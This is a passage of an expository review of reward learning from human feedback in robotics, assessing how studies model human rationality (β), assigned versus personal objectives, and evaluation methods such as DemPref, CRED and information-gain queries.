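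The paper's labels are also confusing. The 2020 version, which preceded the 2023 journal version by Carreno-Medrano and colleagues, puts the low-skill group at an estimated β below 0.7 in its text but gives that group values from 0.87 to 1.0 in its table. The inequality sign in the text is probably reversed. If 0.7 is the boundary, user 07 would have left the low-skill group once the robot's belief in the skilled explanation reached about 43%. By the arithmetic above, that would take five more correct choices. At that point, the robot would still have given the unskilled explanation a higher probability.

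The skill labels also don't mean the same thing as in the simulations, where the researchers counted even β = 1 as medium skill. In the human test, "low" can at most mean low compared with the other five drivers, and even that comparison is doubtful because the drivers' maps and inferred weights differed.

### What more drives and predictions would add

If each student had made several trips, the researchers could have estimated θ and β from some of the trips and tested the estimates on the rest. A momentary slip would be unlikely to recur at the same place, but a preference should recur, and at different junctions if the start and end points changed. The researchers could also have checked whether students improved with practice.

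Even with a single drive, the researchers could have tested predictions. Before each move, the robot's belief implies a probability for every move that the person might make next:

P(next move) = sum over all combinations of (current belief in the combination × probability of the move under that combination).

The robot already computes this number for the move the person actually makes, because Bayes' rule divides by it. Each prediction uses only the earlier moves, so the average logarithm of these numbers over the drive is a fair test score. The researchers could compare this score with those of simpler models. A model that picks among four directions at random gives each move a probability of 25%. A stronger baseline would infer the weights but assume that every driver has medium skill. If joint inference scored no higher than that baseline, estimating each driver's skill would not have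 improved the predictions.

A high score over the whole drive could still be misleading. Nearly every driver keeps going straight in a long aisle, so a rule that repeats the last move would predict most of the drive. Moves at junctions are more informative because the best direction there depends on the driver's objective, but a single trip contains few such moves.

### Errors that repeat

The method treats a person's moves as independent once the weights, the temperature and the current position are fixed. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, argue that people are more consistent than this assumption implies. In their example, a commuter can take route A, B or C to work. Route B is the shortest, but the commuter has taken A for four days in a row. If the robot knows the reward function and cannot revise it, the standard model still predicts B for the fifth day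 with high confidence, because it treats the four earlier choices as unrelated errors.

When the robot doesn't know the reward, as in the warehouse, it does learn from the four days but may learn the wrong thing. Suppose A is worse than B by one unit, C is unavailable and β is 1. The standard model then gives A a probability of 27% each day, and four days of A a probability of 0.5%. A robot that relies on this model has strong reason to conclude that the commuter prefers A or is very unskilled. But if the commuter picked a route once and then stuck to it out of habit, the probability of all four days is 27%, and the last three days add no evidence. Similarly, a driver may swing wide at every corner because of one habit, but the robot counts dozens of separate errors.

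Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative is to assume that people choose a whole policy, and to make better policies more probable. With β as a temperature, their formula is

P(policy) ∝ exp(expected total reward of the policy/β).

A policy specifies how the person behaves in every state, so observing their behavior in some states gives information about their behavior in others. For example, after the person does A four days in a row, the model predicts A again.

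There are far too many possible policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes the current state and a short vector of random numbers, and returns a probability for each action. Each vector stands for one way of doing the task. The training rewards the network for policies that score well and differ from one another. In a small grid world, one number in the vector came to control which way the agent walked around an obstacle on the outward trip, and another controlled the return. When the robot meets a person, it updates its belief about the vector after each of the person's actions. If the reward is known, the training requires no human data.

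On recorded human play in *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together, the new model predicted people's actions far more accurately than the standard choice model. In some environments, the standard model did no better than random guessing. The new model adapted within a single game of less than three minutes. It did about as well as a model trained to imitate people, which needed much more human data from the same kitchen.

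This is good evidence against treating a person's errors as independent, at least in this game. It does not show that the new model would infer a person's objective better, because the researchers already knew the reward. Laidlaw and Dragan hope for better reward inference, and their formula can be used for it. But a robot that allows for habits has one more possible explanation for every regularity in a person's behavior. A driver who crosses the restricted area on every trip may not mind it, or may have settled into a route on the first day. To tell which, the robot would have to see the driver in unfamiliar surroundings, and even then a habit might carry over. Laidlaw and Dragan also note that both models assume people are close to optimal and may fail for very poor performers. That is a serious limitation for a method meant to identify unskilled drivers.

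Other researchers still treat errors as independent but let their size vary. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant β with a function of the state, so the model can represent a driver who is clumsy only in tight corners. Earlier, *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) estimated how skilled each demonstrator is in each state while learning a single policy from all of them. Its method beat competing ones in 21 of 23 settings, including robot control tasks and chess, and improved final reward by 7% on average.

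A 2025 successor, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, adds reward inference. It models two ways a demonstrator can fall short, through random variation in their actions and through bias in the reward they pursue. Its experiments use both simulated and human-generated data.

These two methods pool many people's demonstrations to find one good way of doing a task, which makes them easier to test than the warehouse method. Researchers can run the learned policy and measure its reward, as the 2022 paper did. However, the reward does not show whether the estimates of expertise were right. Pooling also works only if everyone should be doing the same thing. If two warehouse drivers want different things, a method that fits one shared objective will treat at least one driver's preference as an error.

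### When the better model of people gives the worse inference

If researchers know the correct objective, they can also compare models of people by how often each leads the robot to it. Milli and Dragan (2019) did this in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*. They used recordings from an earlier experiment by other researchers to study whether a robot should assume that people are simply doing the task or that they are trying to teach.

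They illustrate the difference with a person who walks either on grass or on pavement. Pavement is always allowed, and the robot has to work out whether grass is too. A literal person simply does the task, so if grass is allowed, they use either surface equally often. A pedagogic person wants to show the robot what is allowed, so they always walk on the grass if they may. If an undecided robot sees someone on the pavement and assumes the person is literal, its belief that grass is forbidden rises from 50% to 67%. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden, and it may be wrong if the person was actually literal.

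Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry is general when the person and the robot share the same payoff. The payoff can be the reward the robot earns or the accuracy of its inference. They call the robot that assumes a literal person the literal robot, and the other the pedagogic robot. The proof compares neighbouring rows in the table below:

| Person | Robot | Rank in theory | Rank with real people |
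|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 1 | 2 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 2 | 1 |
| Literal | Literal | 3 | 3 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 4 | 4 |

When the person is pedagogic, a pedagogic robot does at least as well as a literal one because it makes the best possible use of the person's behaviour. A literal robot does at least as well with a pedagogic person as with a literal one because teaching is supposed to help. When the person is literal, a literal robot does at least as well as a pedagogic one because it has the correct model of the person. The theory therefore predicts that, on any task, a literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person.

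The recordings came from 60 online participants who moved through grid worlds with coloured tiles. Reaching the goal earned 10 points, and each point was worth two cents. Each of three colours was either safe or took away 2 points per step, giving eight possible reward functions. The literal group earned points only for their own moves. Participants in the pedagogic group also earned the points scored by another person, who would watch their demonstration and then act in a different grid. The pedagogic group visited more of the safe colours and sometimes looped over safe tiles, which a robot with a literal model might mistake for poor steering.

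Milli and Dragan modelled literal participants with the choice model applied to Q, as Carreno-Medrano and colleagues do. For pedagogic participants, they added a bonus to the reward of each move:

new reward = ordinary reward + κ × (increase in the literal robot's belief in the true reward function).

The number κ sets how much the person cares about teaching. The researchers used parameter values from an earlier study, where they had been chosen as the best fit to the participants' behaviour. After each demonstration, the robot selected the reward function to which it assigned the highest probability, and the researchers recorded how often the selection was correct.

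As the theory predicted, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal participants than the literal robot did with pedagogic ones. But the literal robot was slightly more accurate than the pedagogic robot even with participants who were trying to teach, although this difference was not statistically significant. With simulated teachers who follow the pedagogic model exactly, the literal robot could have been more accurate only by chance, so a researcher who tested only on them would have had no reason to prefer it.

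Milli and Dragan suspected that people in the pedagogic group differed in how much they taught. Their theory implies that such a mixture harms the pedagogic robot more, and they found some evidence for it in the data. Letting the robot estimate how pedagogic each person is, as Carreno-Medrano and colleagues estimate how skilled each driver is, made no difference to the accuracy of the inference. Milli and Dragan also found that a model which predicts people's behaviour better can make the robot's inference worse.

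A made-up warehouse example shows how this can happen. Nine out of ten drivers keep to the left side of the aisle, whatever their preferences. Drivers who mind the restricted area go around it 60% of the time, and those who don't mind it do so 40% of the time. Robot 1's model has the correct figures for the restricted area but gives left and right equal probability. Robot 2's model has the correct figure for keeping left but slightly reverses the effect of minding the restricted area, predicting that drivers who mind it go around it 49% of the time and those who don't do so 51% of the time.

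| | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical probability given to what the driver does (geometric mean) | 26% | 36% |
| Infers correctly whether the driver minds the area | 60% of the time | 40% of the time |

Robot 2 would score higher in a test on held-out drives because the habit of keeping left is easy to predict. But the habit contains no information about the objective, and on the one choice that does, Robot 2 draws the wrong conclusion more often than not.

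The same could happen with the warehouse recordings, even if each student had driven many times. Milli and Dragan could detect the problem because the experimenters had chosen which colours were safe and therefore knew the reward function behind every demonstration.

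## Experiments that tell participants what to want

In many studies of reward learning with real people, researchers assign participants an objective, as in the grid-world experiment that Milli and Dragan analysed. They explain the objective and ask participants to teach it to a robot through demonstrations, comparisons or corrections. Afterwards the researchers compare the reward the robot has learned with the one they assigned, using the same measures they would use with simulated users.

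Assigning participants an objective provides a ground truth, while the mistakes still come from people instead of a formula. It also makes skill easier to measure, because the experimenter fixes θ and β is the only unknown left. Suppose Blidaru and colleagues had told their students that staying out of a no-go zone was worth a detour of up to 50 metres. A student who drove through a zone to save 10 metres would then have made a mistake, and indifference to the zone could not explain the choice. Both benefits depend on participants understanding the objective and trying to achieve it.

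### Corrections and taught features

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) covers two experiments in which people pushed a robot arm to correct how it carried a cup. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues first published the experiments in 2017 and 2018. The researchers set the objective and showed participants both the robot's initial path and the desired path.

In the first experiment, ten people worked with a robot that learned from their pushes and another that yielded to each push, then returned to its original path. They used less force and pushed for less time with the learning robot, and the cup's path came closer to the assigned one (p < 0.0001 for each measure).

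The second experiment, with twelve people, dealt with unintended corrections. Someone who pushes the arm down to bring the cup nearer the table may tilt the cup by accident. The simplest update treats the whole change as intended:

new θ̂ = old θ̂ + α × (features of the corrected path − features of the robot's path),

where α sets how far one push moves the estimate. If the push changes the height feature by 0.4 and the tilt feature by 0.1, the robot revises both weights. The alternative is to revise only the weight of the feature that changed most, here height, on the assumption that people correct one thing at a time.

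The two rules produced identical behaviour when a simulated user corrected the robot perfectly. The researchers then simulated a user who tended to accidentally pull the arm towards their own body. That user had to correct the robot during 5.24 timesteps on average when it updated every weight, but only 3.56 when it updated one.

The results with real participants were mixed. When the height and tilt weights were both wrong at the start, updating one weight at a time brought the final estimate closer to the assigned weights than updating all the weights at once (p < 0.0001). When only the height weight was wrong, the overall estimates did not differ significantly, and updating all the weights estimated the height weight more accurately.

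If the researchers had not assigned an objective, they could not have called the tilt an accident, since a participant might have wanted the cup tilted. But the participants had seen the desired path and knew which features the robot considered and which rule it used. Some may have been copying a path rather than pursuing an objective.

People can also teach a robot a feature it lacks. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), a person starts the arm where the feature is strongest, say directly above a laptop, and moves it to where the feature no longer matters. Twelve people each taught three assigned features in a simulator, using ten such movements per feature. The features they taught were far more accurate than random ones (p < 0.0001) and somewhat less accurate than those the researchers taught. The latter difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), but a test on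 12 people could easily miss a real difference.

When the robot used the participants' features to learn a whole reward, that reward was still more accurate than one learned from expert demonstrations alone. However, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the journal version, also notes that experts gave the corrections that taught the robot how to combine the new features with the ones it knew, so none of the rewards in this test came entirely from ordinary users.

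### A temperature for each kind of feedback

Steering a robot is usually harder than saying which of two paths is better, so one β may not suit both. Ghosal and colleagues use assigned objectives to measure a separate β for each kind of feedback. They give a person a known reward function, collect feedback based on it, and pick the β that makes this feedback most probable. The robot then uses that β to interpret feedback about reward functions it doesn't know.

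Their simulated users moved through grids of coloured squares, with a reward for each colour. The researchers fitted β to 20 pieces of feedback, five for each of four known reward functions, and inferred an unknown reward function from five more. They simulated demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, in which a person watches the robot and chooses when to halt it. When the feedback was very noisy, the robot with the fitted β had much lower regret than one with β set to 1, and nearly matched one given the true β.

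Assuming β = 1 did much more harm when the simulated users were noisier than that than when they were more precise. In other words, assuming too much rationality was worse than assuming too little. One reason, as with Carreno-Medrano and colleagues' simulated drivers, is that a single mistake can almost rule out the true weights. If a choice is worse than the best option by an amount L, by the person's own objective, then

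P(choice given the true weights) ≤ exp(−L/β).

Halving the assumed β squares this bound. With L = 1, the bound is 37% at β = 1, 14% at β = 0.5 and 0.005% at β = 0.1. A robot that assumes too high a β learns more slowly, but it can still behave well by acting on the average of its belief.

Assuming the wrong β can mislead a robot even about a perfectly rational person. Ghosal and colleagues also argue that it can't, because the person's true reward function remains a best-fitting explanation of their choices whatever β the robot assumes, but the careful warehouse driver is a counterexample. She has weights (0.6, 0.4) and prefers the shortcut through the restricted area. If the robot assumes β = 1, her own weights give that choice a probability of 55%, while the weights (1, 0) give it 73%, so the wrong weights fit better. Assuming too little rationality also seemed to do little harm in the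 simulations partly because they measured regret. When the researchers measured the error in the weights instead, it did reduce accuracy.

The researchers next simulated users with systematic biases, which no value of β describes exactly. Fitting β reduced regret for users who undervalued later rewards and for users who paid too much attention to the most intense moments. It didn't help with users who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. For those users, the best-fitting β changed from one reward function to the next, so a value measured on one was a poor guide to another. Even where fitting helped, a robot that knew the exact bias often did much better.

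The temperature also affects which kind of feedback a robot should ask for. In the simulations, demonstrations were the most informative feedback from highly rational users, but comparisons were more informative from erratic ones. An erratic demonstrator chooses among many options, most of which reveal little, whereas the robot can pick two revealing options for a comparison. When simulated users were poor at demonstrations (β = 10) and good at comparisons (β = 0.1), a robot that assumed β = 1 for every kind of feedback lost much of its accuracy because it asked for the wrong kind.

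Seven people then took part in a user study on similar grids. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned reward functions. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard by having the marker advance six steps a second and keep sliding in its last direction if the participant pressed nothing. The comparisons had no time limit, and the screen listed how many steps each path spent on each colour.

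For each participant, the researchers fitted β on four of the reward functions and inferred the fifth, which gave 35 tests. The fitted β improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which participants answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the robot could choose between the two kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001). These p-values may be too small, because each participant contributed five of the 35 tests, and the researchers computed the error bars as if all 35 were independent.

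Such a study shows that measuring β is worthwhile when one kind of feedback is much harder to give than another. It is less helpful for measuring β in a home or warehouse, where nobody can assign the user an objective for calibration. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a robot could instead fit β while still uncertain about the reward, but the robot would then again have to separate β from the reward.

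### Comparisons under assigned weights

Ghosal and colleagues' study showed participants the relevant numbers on the screen alongside the comparisons. The *CRED* user study gave them only an objective in words and arrows drawn over a picture of the environment. CRED samples several possible weight vectors from the robot's current belief, plans the best trajectory for each, and selects the pair whose comparison should give the robot the most information. It also searches for an environment that makes the difference visible, for instance by changing which roads have asphalt.

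Twenty-five participants used CRED and two alternatives, answering six comparisons per task. One alternative planned trajectories from the robot's average estimate, with some random exploration. The other chose from random trajectories in randomly varied environments. In the tabletop task, participants were told to keep the robot from carrying coffee over electronics. In the navigation task, they were told to keep a delivery robot off asphalt and learned that it might use more energy on grass.

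The researchers scored each learned reward by its correlation with the assigned reward over a grid of feature values. The table gives median scores, with the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores) in brackets.

| Method | Tabletop | Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 (0.01) | 0.78 (0.25) |
| Random trajectories | 0.75 (0.08) | 0.57 (0.21) |
| Average estimate | 0.51 (0.88) | 0.38 (0.59) |

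Participants also reported a lower workload with CRED and found its questions easier to answer. The researchers used Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which rank the differences between each participant's own scores, and corrected for multiple comparisons. CRED was significantly more accurate in every case except against random trajectories on the tabletop, despite medians of 0.97 and 0.75. In that case, a few participants had very different scores from the rest, and the researchers suggest they may not have followed the instructions.

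A high correlation may mean mainly that the robot has learned the one feature that dominates the objective. For a weighted sum of features on a full grid, the correlation equals weight similarity after multiplying each weight by the spread of its feature. The assigned navigation weights were −1 for path length, −5 for asphalt, −2 for grass and −0.1 each for paving and concrete. If all features had the same spread, which they surely did not in the study, a robot that had learned only to avoid asphalt would score 0.91, higher than CRED's median.

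Participants also had no way to know those weights. If the distances share a unit, a metre of asphalt carries a total penalty of 6, the same as two metres of grass or about five and a half metres of paving. Someone told only to avoid asphalt might accept a detour ten times as long. The robot could then infer that person's trade-off correctly and lose points for it, so the wording of the task may explain part of the shortfall in the navigation scores.

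### Asking about a neglected feature

Merker and colleagues used assigned objectives to test whether a robot gets better demonstrations by naming the feature it is unsure about. Twelve people guided a Franka arm by hand as it carried a mug across a table. They had four objectives: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from electronics and from people. The experimenter repeated these before each of three conditions, which every participant completed in varying order:

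- In the unguided condition, the robot only requested a demonstration.
- In the rollout condition, it first showed how it would currently move the mug.
- In the explanation condition, it named the feature it was unsure about.

In each condition, participants gave three practice demonstrations, then three about distance to a person and three about distance to a laptop. The researchers added these to a fixed set of earlier demonstrations that did not account for the relevant feature, fitted a reward, and measured how well the resulting trajectories scored on the assigned reward.

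Explanations raised the score by an average of 0.021, where 1 is the full range of possible scores. Unguided requests lowered it by 0.018 and rollouts by 0.016. The effect of condition was significant (F(2,22) = 14.94, p < 0.001). The differences between explanations and each alternative were also significant but small, at about 0.04.

Most of that gain came from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. After an explanation, the robot assumed the person was attending closely to the named feature and much less to the others, so it gave that feature a low temperature. When the researchers removed this weighting, explanations lowered the score by 0.017, about as much as the other conditions did. When they applied it in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183). They argue that only an explanation justifies the weighting, because otherwise the robot cannot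 determine what the person was attending to. That is reasonable, but the study provides little evidence that the demonstrations themselves taught the robot more.

The demonstrations changed, partly in an unhelpful way. Participants' average distance from the named object stayed nearly the same, but distances varied much more between participants. On the task about people, the standard deviation rose from 0.022 in the unguided condition to 0.099. All participants had heard several times that the robot should stay away from electronics, but some took its uncertainty about the laptop as a request to show a safe working distance, and came closer than before. Others kept as far away as they could.

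Explanations did not significantly reduce the workload (p = 0.48), and participants did not clearly prefer them. Five chose explanations, five chose rollouts and two chose unguided requests.

The study also doesn't test the case that motivated the method, in which the robot cannot tell whether a person has overlooked a feature or doesn't care about it. The researchers told every participant to care about all four features, and the explanation always named the right one. To test whether the question distinguishes the two cases, they could give some participants an objective in which the laptop doesn't matter and check whether the robot learns a weight near zero for it.

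### Telling a misunderstanding from an inference error

CRED's unusual participants show the main weakness of assigned objectives, which is that a method can score badly because participants didn't pursue the objective they were given. If someone misreads the task and consistently avoids fruit instead of electronics, a perfect inference method will learn that they want to avoid fruit, and the researchers will record a large error. The same happens if someone doesn't care and answers at random.

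Participants can also pursue a goal of their own alongside the assigned objective. Suppose the assigned weights for distance and staying out of a restricted area are (0.5, 0.5), but a participant wants to finish early and acts on (0.7, 0.3). If robots are scored against the assigned weights, one that correctly infers (0.7, 0.3) scores worse than one that always answers (0.5, 0.5).

A comprehension check can catch obvious misreadings of the instructions before the teaching starts. The researcher asks a question whose answer follows from the assigned objective, such as whether a short asphalt route is better than a slightly longer paved one. Participants who get it wrong can hear the instructions again. If the researchers exclude them instead, they should report the results with and without them, since the remaining participants may be more careful than ordinary users.

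Researchers can run a similar check on comparisons they have already collected by counting how many agree with the assigned reward. A participant answering at random would agree on all six comparisons only 1.6% of the time, and one who had reversed the instruction would disagree on nearly all of them. If the answers agree with the assigned reward but the estimate is still far off, the error comes from the inference or the choice of questions.

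Collecting two kinds of feedback on the same objective also helps separate misunderstanding the objective from difficulty demonstrating it. The participants in Ghosal and colleagues' study answered comparisons almost perfectly, so they evidently understood the reward functions. Most of their errors in demonstrations must therefore have come from the controls or the time pressure. A participant in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* made the same distinction, saying "I know what it wants, but the interface makes it difficult".

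Practice rounds reduce both problems. In that study, participants first taught a practice feature, then saw a three-dimensional picture of what the robot had learned, so they could notice a misunderstanding before the real test. Ghosal and colleagues allowed unlimited practice and kept the reward for each colour on the screen, so nobody had to remember it. But practice also makes people better at the task, so a robot that uses a β measured after practice will assume a beginner is more rational than they are. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, assuming too much rationality was more harmful than assuming too little.

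Some researchers offer money to make people care about the outcome, which practice and comprehension checks don't do. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), 60 people corrected a robot arm that placed shapes into holes of the matching colour. They believed the robot was learning from them and that their pay depended on its successes. The robot actually followed preset motions, and everyone received the full bonus. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) draws on a study of 120 people with the same arrangement.

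A bonus for success gives participants a reason to get the shape into the right hole, but not to weigh path length against height in the proportions the researchers chose. They have a reason to do that only if their pay depends on the assigned reward itself, as it did in the grid worlds that Milli and Dragan analysed.

Mehta and Losey let participants choose part of the objective themselves. In their user study, 15 people taught a robot arm, and each marked their goal at the start of every interaction. This records what the person intended before they make any teaching errors, and nobody has to memorise someone else's goal. Marking a goal works for a location on a table, but people would find it much harder to mark how many metres of detour they would accept to avoid a metre of asphalt.

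## Studies of participants' own preferences

Some robots have to learn personal preferences, such as how close a car should drive to the one in front or how fast an arm should move near someone's hands. Researchers can't assign the right answer, because only the participant can say what it is. These studies therefore let participants teach the robot what they want, then either ask them to judge the result or test the robot's estimate on answers it has not seen.

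### Checks that need no known objective

The most direct check is whether the estimated preferences predict choices that were not used to estimate them. A participant might answer 50 comparisons, with 40 used to estimate the preference weights and 10 held out for testing. With only ten test answers, a robot that is right 80% of the time in the long run will usually get anywhere from six to ten right. When researchers compare two methods that choose their own questions, they need to test both on the same set of pairs. Otherwise the method that asks easier questions will score better, regardless of what it has learned.

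Researchers can also ask some questions twice, a few minutes apart, and count how often the answers agree. This measures the person, not the robot. Swapping left and right the second time helps catch participants who aren't really comparing the options, because someone who always presses the left key would then contradict themselves every time instead of looking perfectly consistent.

In a blind comparison, the robot performs the behaviour it has learned and an alternative, and the participant picks one without knowing which is which. The result depends heavily on the alternative. People will prefer almost any sensible behaviour to a random one, so beating random motion is weak evidence that the robot has learned a participant's preferences. A more demanding alternative is behaviour the robot learned from a different participant. If people like that just as much as the behaviour learned from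 them, the robot may have learned what most people want, in which case estimating each person's weights has added nothing.

Participants rate their satisfaction by saying how far they agree with a statement such as "The robot did what I wanted". Their ratings reflect the whole experience, including the controls and the waiting. This makes the ratings useful to anyone who wants to sell the robot, but it also means a researcher can't tell from a low rating whether the estimated weights were wrong.

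### How a person's consistency limits prediction

People sometimes answer the same question differently, so even a robot that knew their preferences exactly would mispredict some of their choices. Suppose a person picks the option they prefer with probability p each time, independently of earlier answers. They give the same answer twice with probability

r = p² + (1 − p)².

The best possible prediction is always the preferred option, which is right with probability p. Solving for p gives the highest accuracy any robot can expect:

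p = (1 + √(2r − 1))/2.

If a participant's repeated answers agree 80% of the time, the limit on prediction accuracy is 89%, so a robot that predicts 85% of this person's choices is doing very well. A score of 97% on a large test should make the researchers suspicious, because the data used for fitting may have included test answers.

The formula assumes that all the questions are equally hard. Suppose that 60% of them are obvious and the participant answers the rest at random, choosing either option with equal probability. Repeated answers again agree 80% of the time, but no robot can predict more than 80% of the choices. For any mixture of easy and hard questions, the true limit lies between r and the value from the formula.

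The estimate of r is uncertain. With 20 repeated questions, an agreement of 80% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and lowering or raising r by that much changes the formula's limit to 82% or 94%. People may also remember their first answers and repeat them, which would make both r and the limit too high.

The choice model implies the same kind of limit. When two options differ in reward by β, even a robot with the exact values of θ and β predicts the choice correctly only 73% of the time. Low accuracy on held-out choices can therefore mean that the options were close in reward.

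### DemPref on simulated users and on a real arm

A line of work that began in 2019 shows how much the measure of success can change between simulated and real users. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) introduced DemPref, in which the robot forms a rough belief about the reward weights from a demonstration, then refines it by asking the user to compare pairs of trajectories. The robot chooses each pair so that either answer will rule out many of the remaining possible weights, a strategy called volume removal.

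In simulation, the researchers fixed a true weight vector and had a planner produce demonstrations that maximised the corresponding reward. They measured the average cosine similarity between the true weights and the robot's belief, over eight runs per condition. One demonstration saved many comparisons:

| Task | Comparisons after one demonstration | Comparisons needed for the same accuracy without one |
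|---|---|---|
| Driving on a highway | 10 | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 | 35 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 10 | 20 |

On the arm task, starting from three demonstrations gave worse estimates than starting from one, which the researchers attributed to the lower quality of demonstrations on that task.

In the user study, 15 people trained a physical Fetch, a mobile robot with one arm, by steering the arm from a keyboard. The researchers told them to bring the gripper as close as possible to a goal while avoiding a block and staying low. Participants decided for themselves how much each of these mattered, so there were no true weights to compare the estimate with.

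Each participant trained the robot twice, once with five demonstrations and once with DemPref, which used one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The robot then performed three trajectories from each learned reward in a rearranged scene, and participants said which robot had done the task better and which system they would rather use. They favoured DemPref on both questions (p = 0.0201 for each). The researchers' test gives that value if 12 of the 15 participants chose DemPref, while an exact test would give about 0.035.

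Participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = 0.297), although many had struggled with the keyboard. Several complained about the wait for each comparison, which was about 45 seconds, or more than 11 minutes in total for 15 comparisons.

The simulation had not predicted this preference. Palan and colleagues chose the amounts of feedback so that a simulated user would teach the robot about equally well with either system. A planner produced the simulated demonstrations, whereas the participants giving their own often couldn't make the arm go where they wanted.

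In several cases, the robot trained only on demonstrations also learned to put too much weight on avoiding collisions. This became clear in a test scene where the block stood closer to the robot than in training, and the robot made no attempt to reach the goal. Cosine similarity, the measure used in the simulation, can miss such a failure.

The user study also did not test the main finding from simulation. In simulation, the researchers compared DemPref with comparisons alone, but no participant trained the robot using only comparisons. Participants had used both systems themselves, and the paper does not describe any attempt to hide which robot was which, so their judgments of the trajectories may partly reflect how they felt about the training.

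### Questions that people can answer

One DemPref user found it hard to work out what the robot was asking in its comparisons. In *Asking Easy Questions*, also from 2019, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues identified a flaw in volume removal that can produce such questions. The strategy favours pairs for which the robot cannot predict the answer, and the researchers proved that two identical trajectories get the highest possible score. Volume removal works in practice because the search usually stops at some other pair, but that pair may still be hard to judge. In their example, a robot learning how fast it should move asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

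Their alternative is to choose the question with the highest expected information gain:

information gain = the robot's uncertainty about the answer − the person's own uncertainty when answering.

The second term is an average over the weights the robot considers possible. For a choice between two options, each term is at most one bit. A pair of identical options scores 1 − 1 = 0, because the person can only guess. If one option is clearly better under half of the possible weight vectors and the other is clearly better under the rest, the robot can't predict the answer but the person will be sure of it, so the pair scores 1 − 0 = 1. Volume removal gives both pairs the same score.

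With simulated users, the researchers knew the right answer to every question. With people they did not, and had to measure something else:

| What the researchers wanted to know | With simulated users | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Are the questions easy? | How often the user picks the worse option | Ease ratings, and whether the person can tell the options apart |
| Has the robot learned the right reward? | Similarity to the true weights | Which of two final trajectories fits the person's preferences better |

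In simulations with 100 random reward functions on each of four tasks, learning was faster with information gain than with volume removal on every task. When simulated users had to pick one of the two options, they gave an average of 2.8 to 3.5 wrong answers with information gain, depending on the task, and 5.1 to 6.0 with volume removal.

The researchers then recruited 15 people for two of the simulated tasks, driving and tossing an object into a basket, and 12 for the physical Fetch robot. Each person answered 30 questions per task, half from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each question. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). Those questions also included fewer pairs that participants couldn't tell apart, though the difference was significant only for driving and tossing.

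At the end, participants saw a trajectory planned from each learned reward and rated how much they agreed that trajectory A fitted their preferences better than trajectory B. They significantly preferred the information gain trajectory (p < 0.05). As the paper describes it, A always came from information gain, so a general tendency to agree with statements would have favoured this new method. Swapping A and B in the statement for half the participants would have removed this bias.

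Simulated users and people agreed on which method was better, but the evidence from people about the learned reward comes only from the two simulated tasks. Bıyık and colleagues skipped the final comparison on the physical Fetch robot because planning the trajectories would have taken too long, so that study tested only how easy the questions were.

That is still a useful test of the choice model. Information gain relies on the model to predict which questions a person will find easy, and people did find those questions easier. An exercise at the start, in which participants ranked the features by importance, may have helped the predictions match people's experience. The researchers included it to encourage consistent answers, but it also gave participants a reason to judge trajectories by the robot's list of features, as a simulated user does.

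The group later combined the two ideas into one method that starts with demonstrations and then asks information-gain questions. They proved that, under the choice model, this order yields at least as much information as asking the questions first, and they checked the result on simulated users. With real people, the two parts had been tested only separately. The participants who gave demonstrations answered volume-removal questions, and those who answered information-gain questions gave no demonstrations.

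### Learning while the person works

Someone making dinner with a robot has little attention to spare for teaching it. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed a method that learns from the person's work on the shared task as well as from explicit feedback. In their experiments, a robot passes ingredients to a person who assembles a pizza. The person can press one button to approve the robot's last action or another to reject it. The robot also treats each of the person's actions as a choice among those available at that moment, so adding the cheese before the sauce is evidence about the order the person likes.

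The method uses the same preference weights for both kinds of feedback. Six of the eight weights were for the order of ingredients, and the other two were for how many ingredients may be on the work surface at once.

In 100 simulated collaborations of ten pizzas each, the combination was more accurate than either kind of feedback alone (p < 0.0001). Some of the advantage came from how the researchers set up the simulation. Their simulated users always pressed the right button, but in a third of the tests the robot assumed that people press almost at random (a temperature of 10). Learning from buttons alone did worst in those tests, with an error of 0.44. But the combination also did best at temperatures of 1 and 0.1, with errors of 0.08 and 0.09.

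Twenty-one people then each made three pizzas with a real robot arm. Weight error in the table is the length of the difference between the estimated and correct weights. Conflicts are the share of the robot's actions that would be suboptimal under the correct weights if the robot acted on its estimate.

| Feedback used | Weight error, simulated users | Weight error, people | Conflicts, people |
|---|---|---|---|
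| Buttons only | 0.25 | 1.01 | 47% |
| The person's actions only | 0.24 | 0.91 | 33% |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.85 | 36% |

Candon and colleagues report in their abstract that the real-world evaluation showed a similar trend to the simulation. The kind of feedback had no statistically significant overall effect on the weight error (F(2,40) = 2.77, p = 0.07). The only significant result was that buttons alone did worse than the average of the three conditions (p = 0.037). The researchers advise caution because they made no direct comparisons between conditions.

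There is little evidence that adding the buttons to the person's actions helped. Adding them reduced the weight error by 0.06, about one standard error, and the result for conflicts was slightly worse. A sample of 21 could easily miss a moderate benefit, so the study doesn't show that the buttons are useless.

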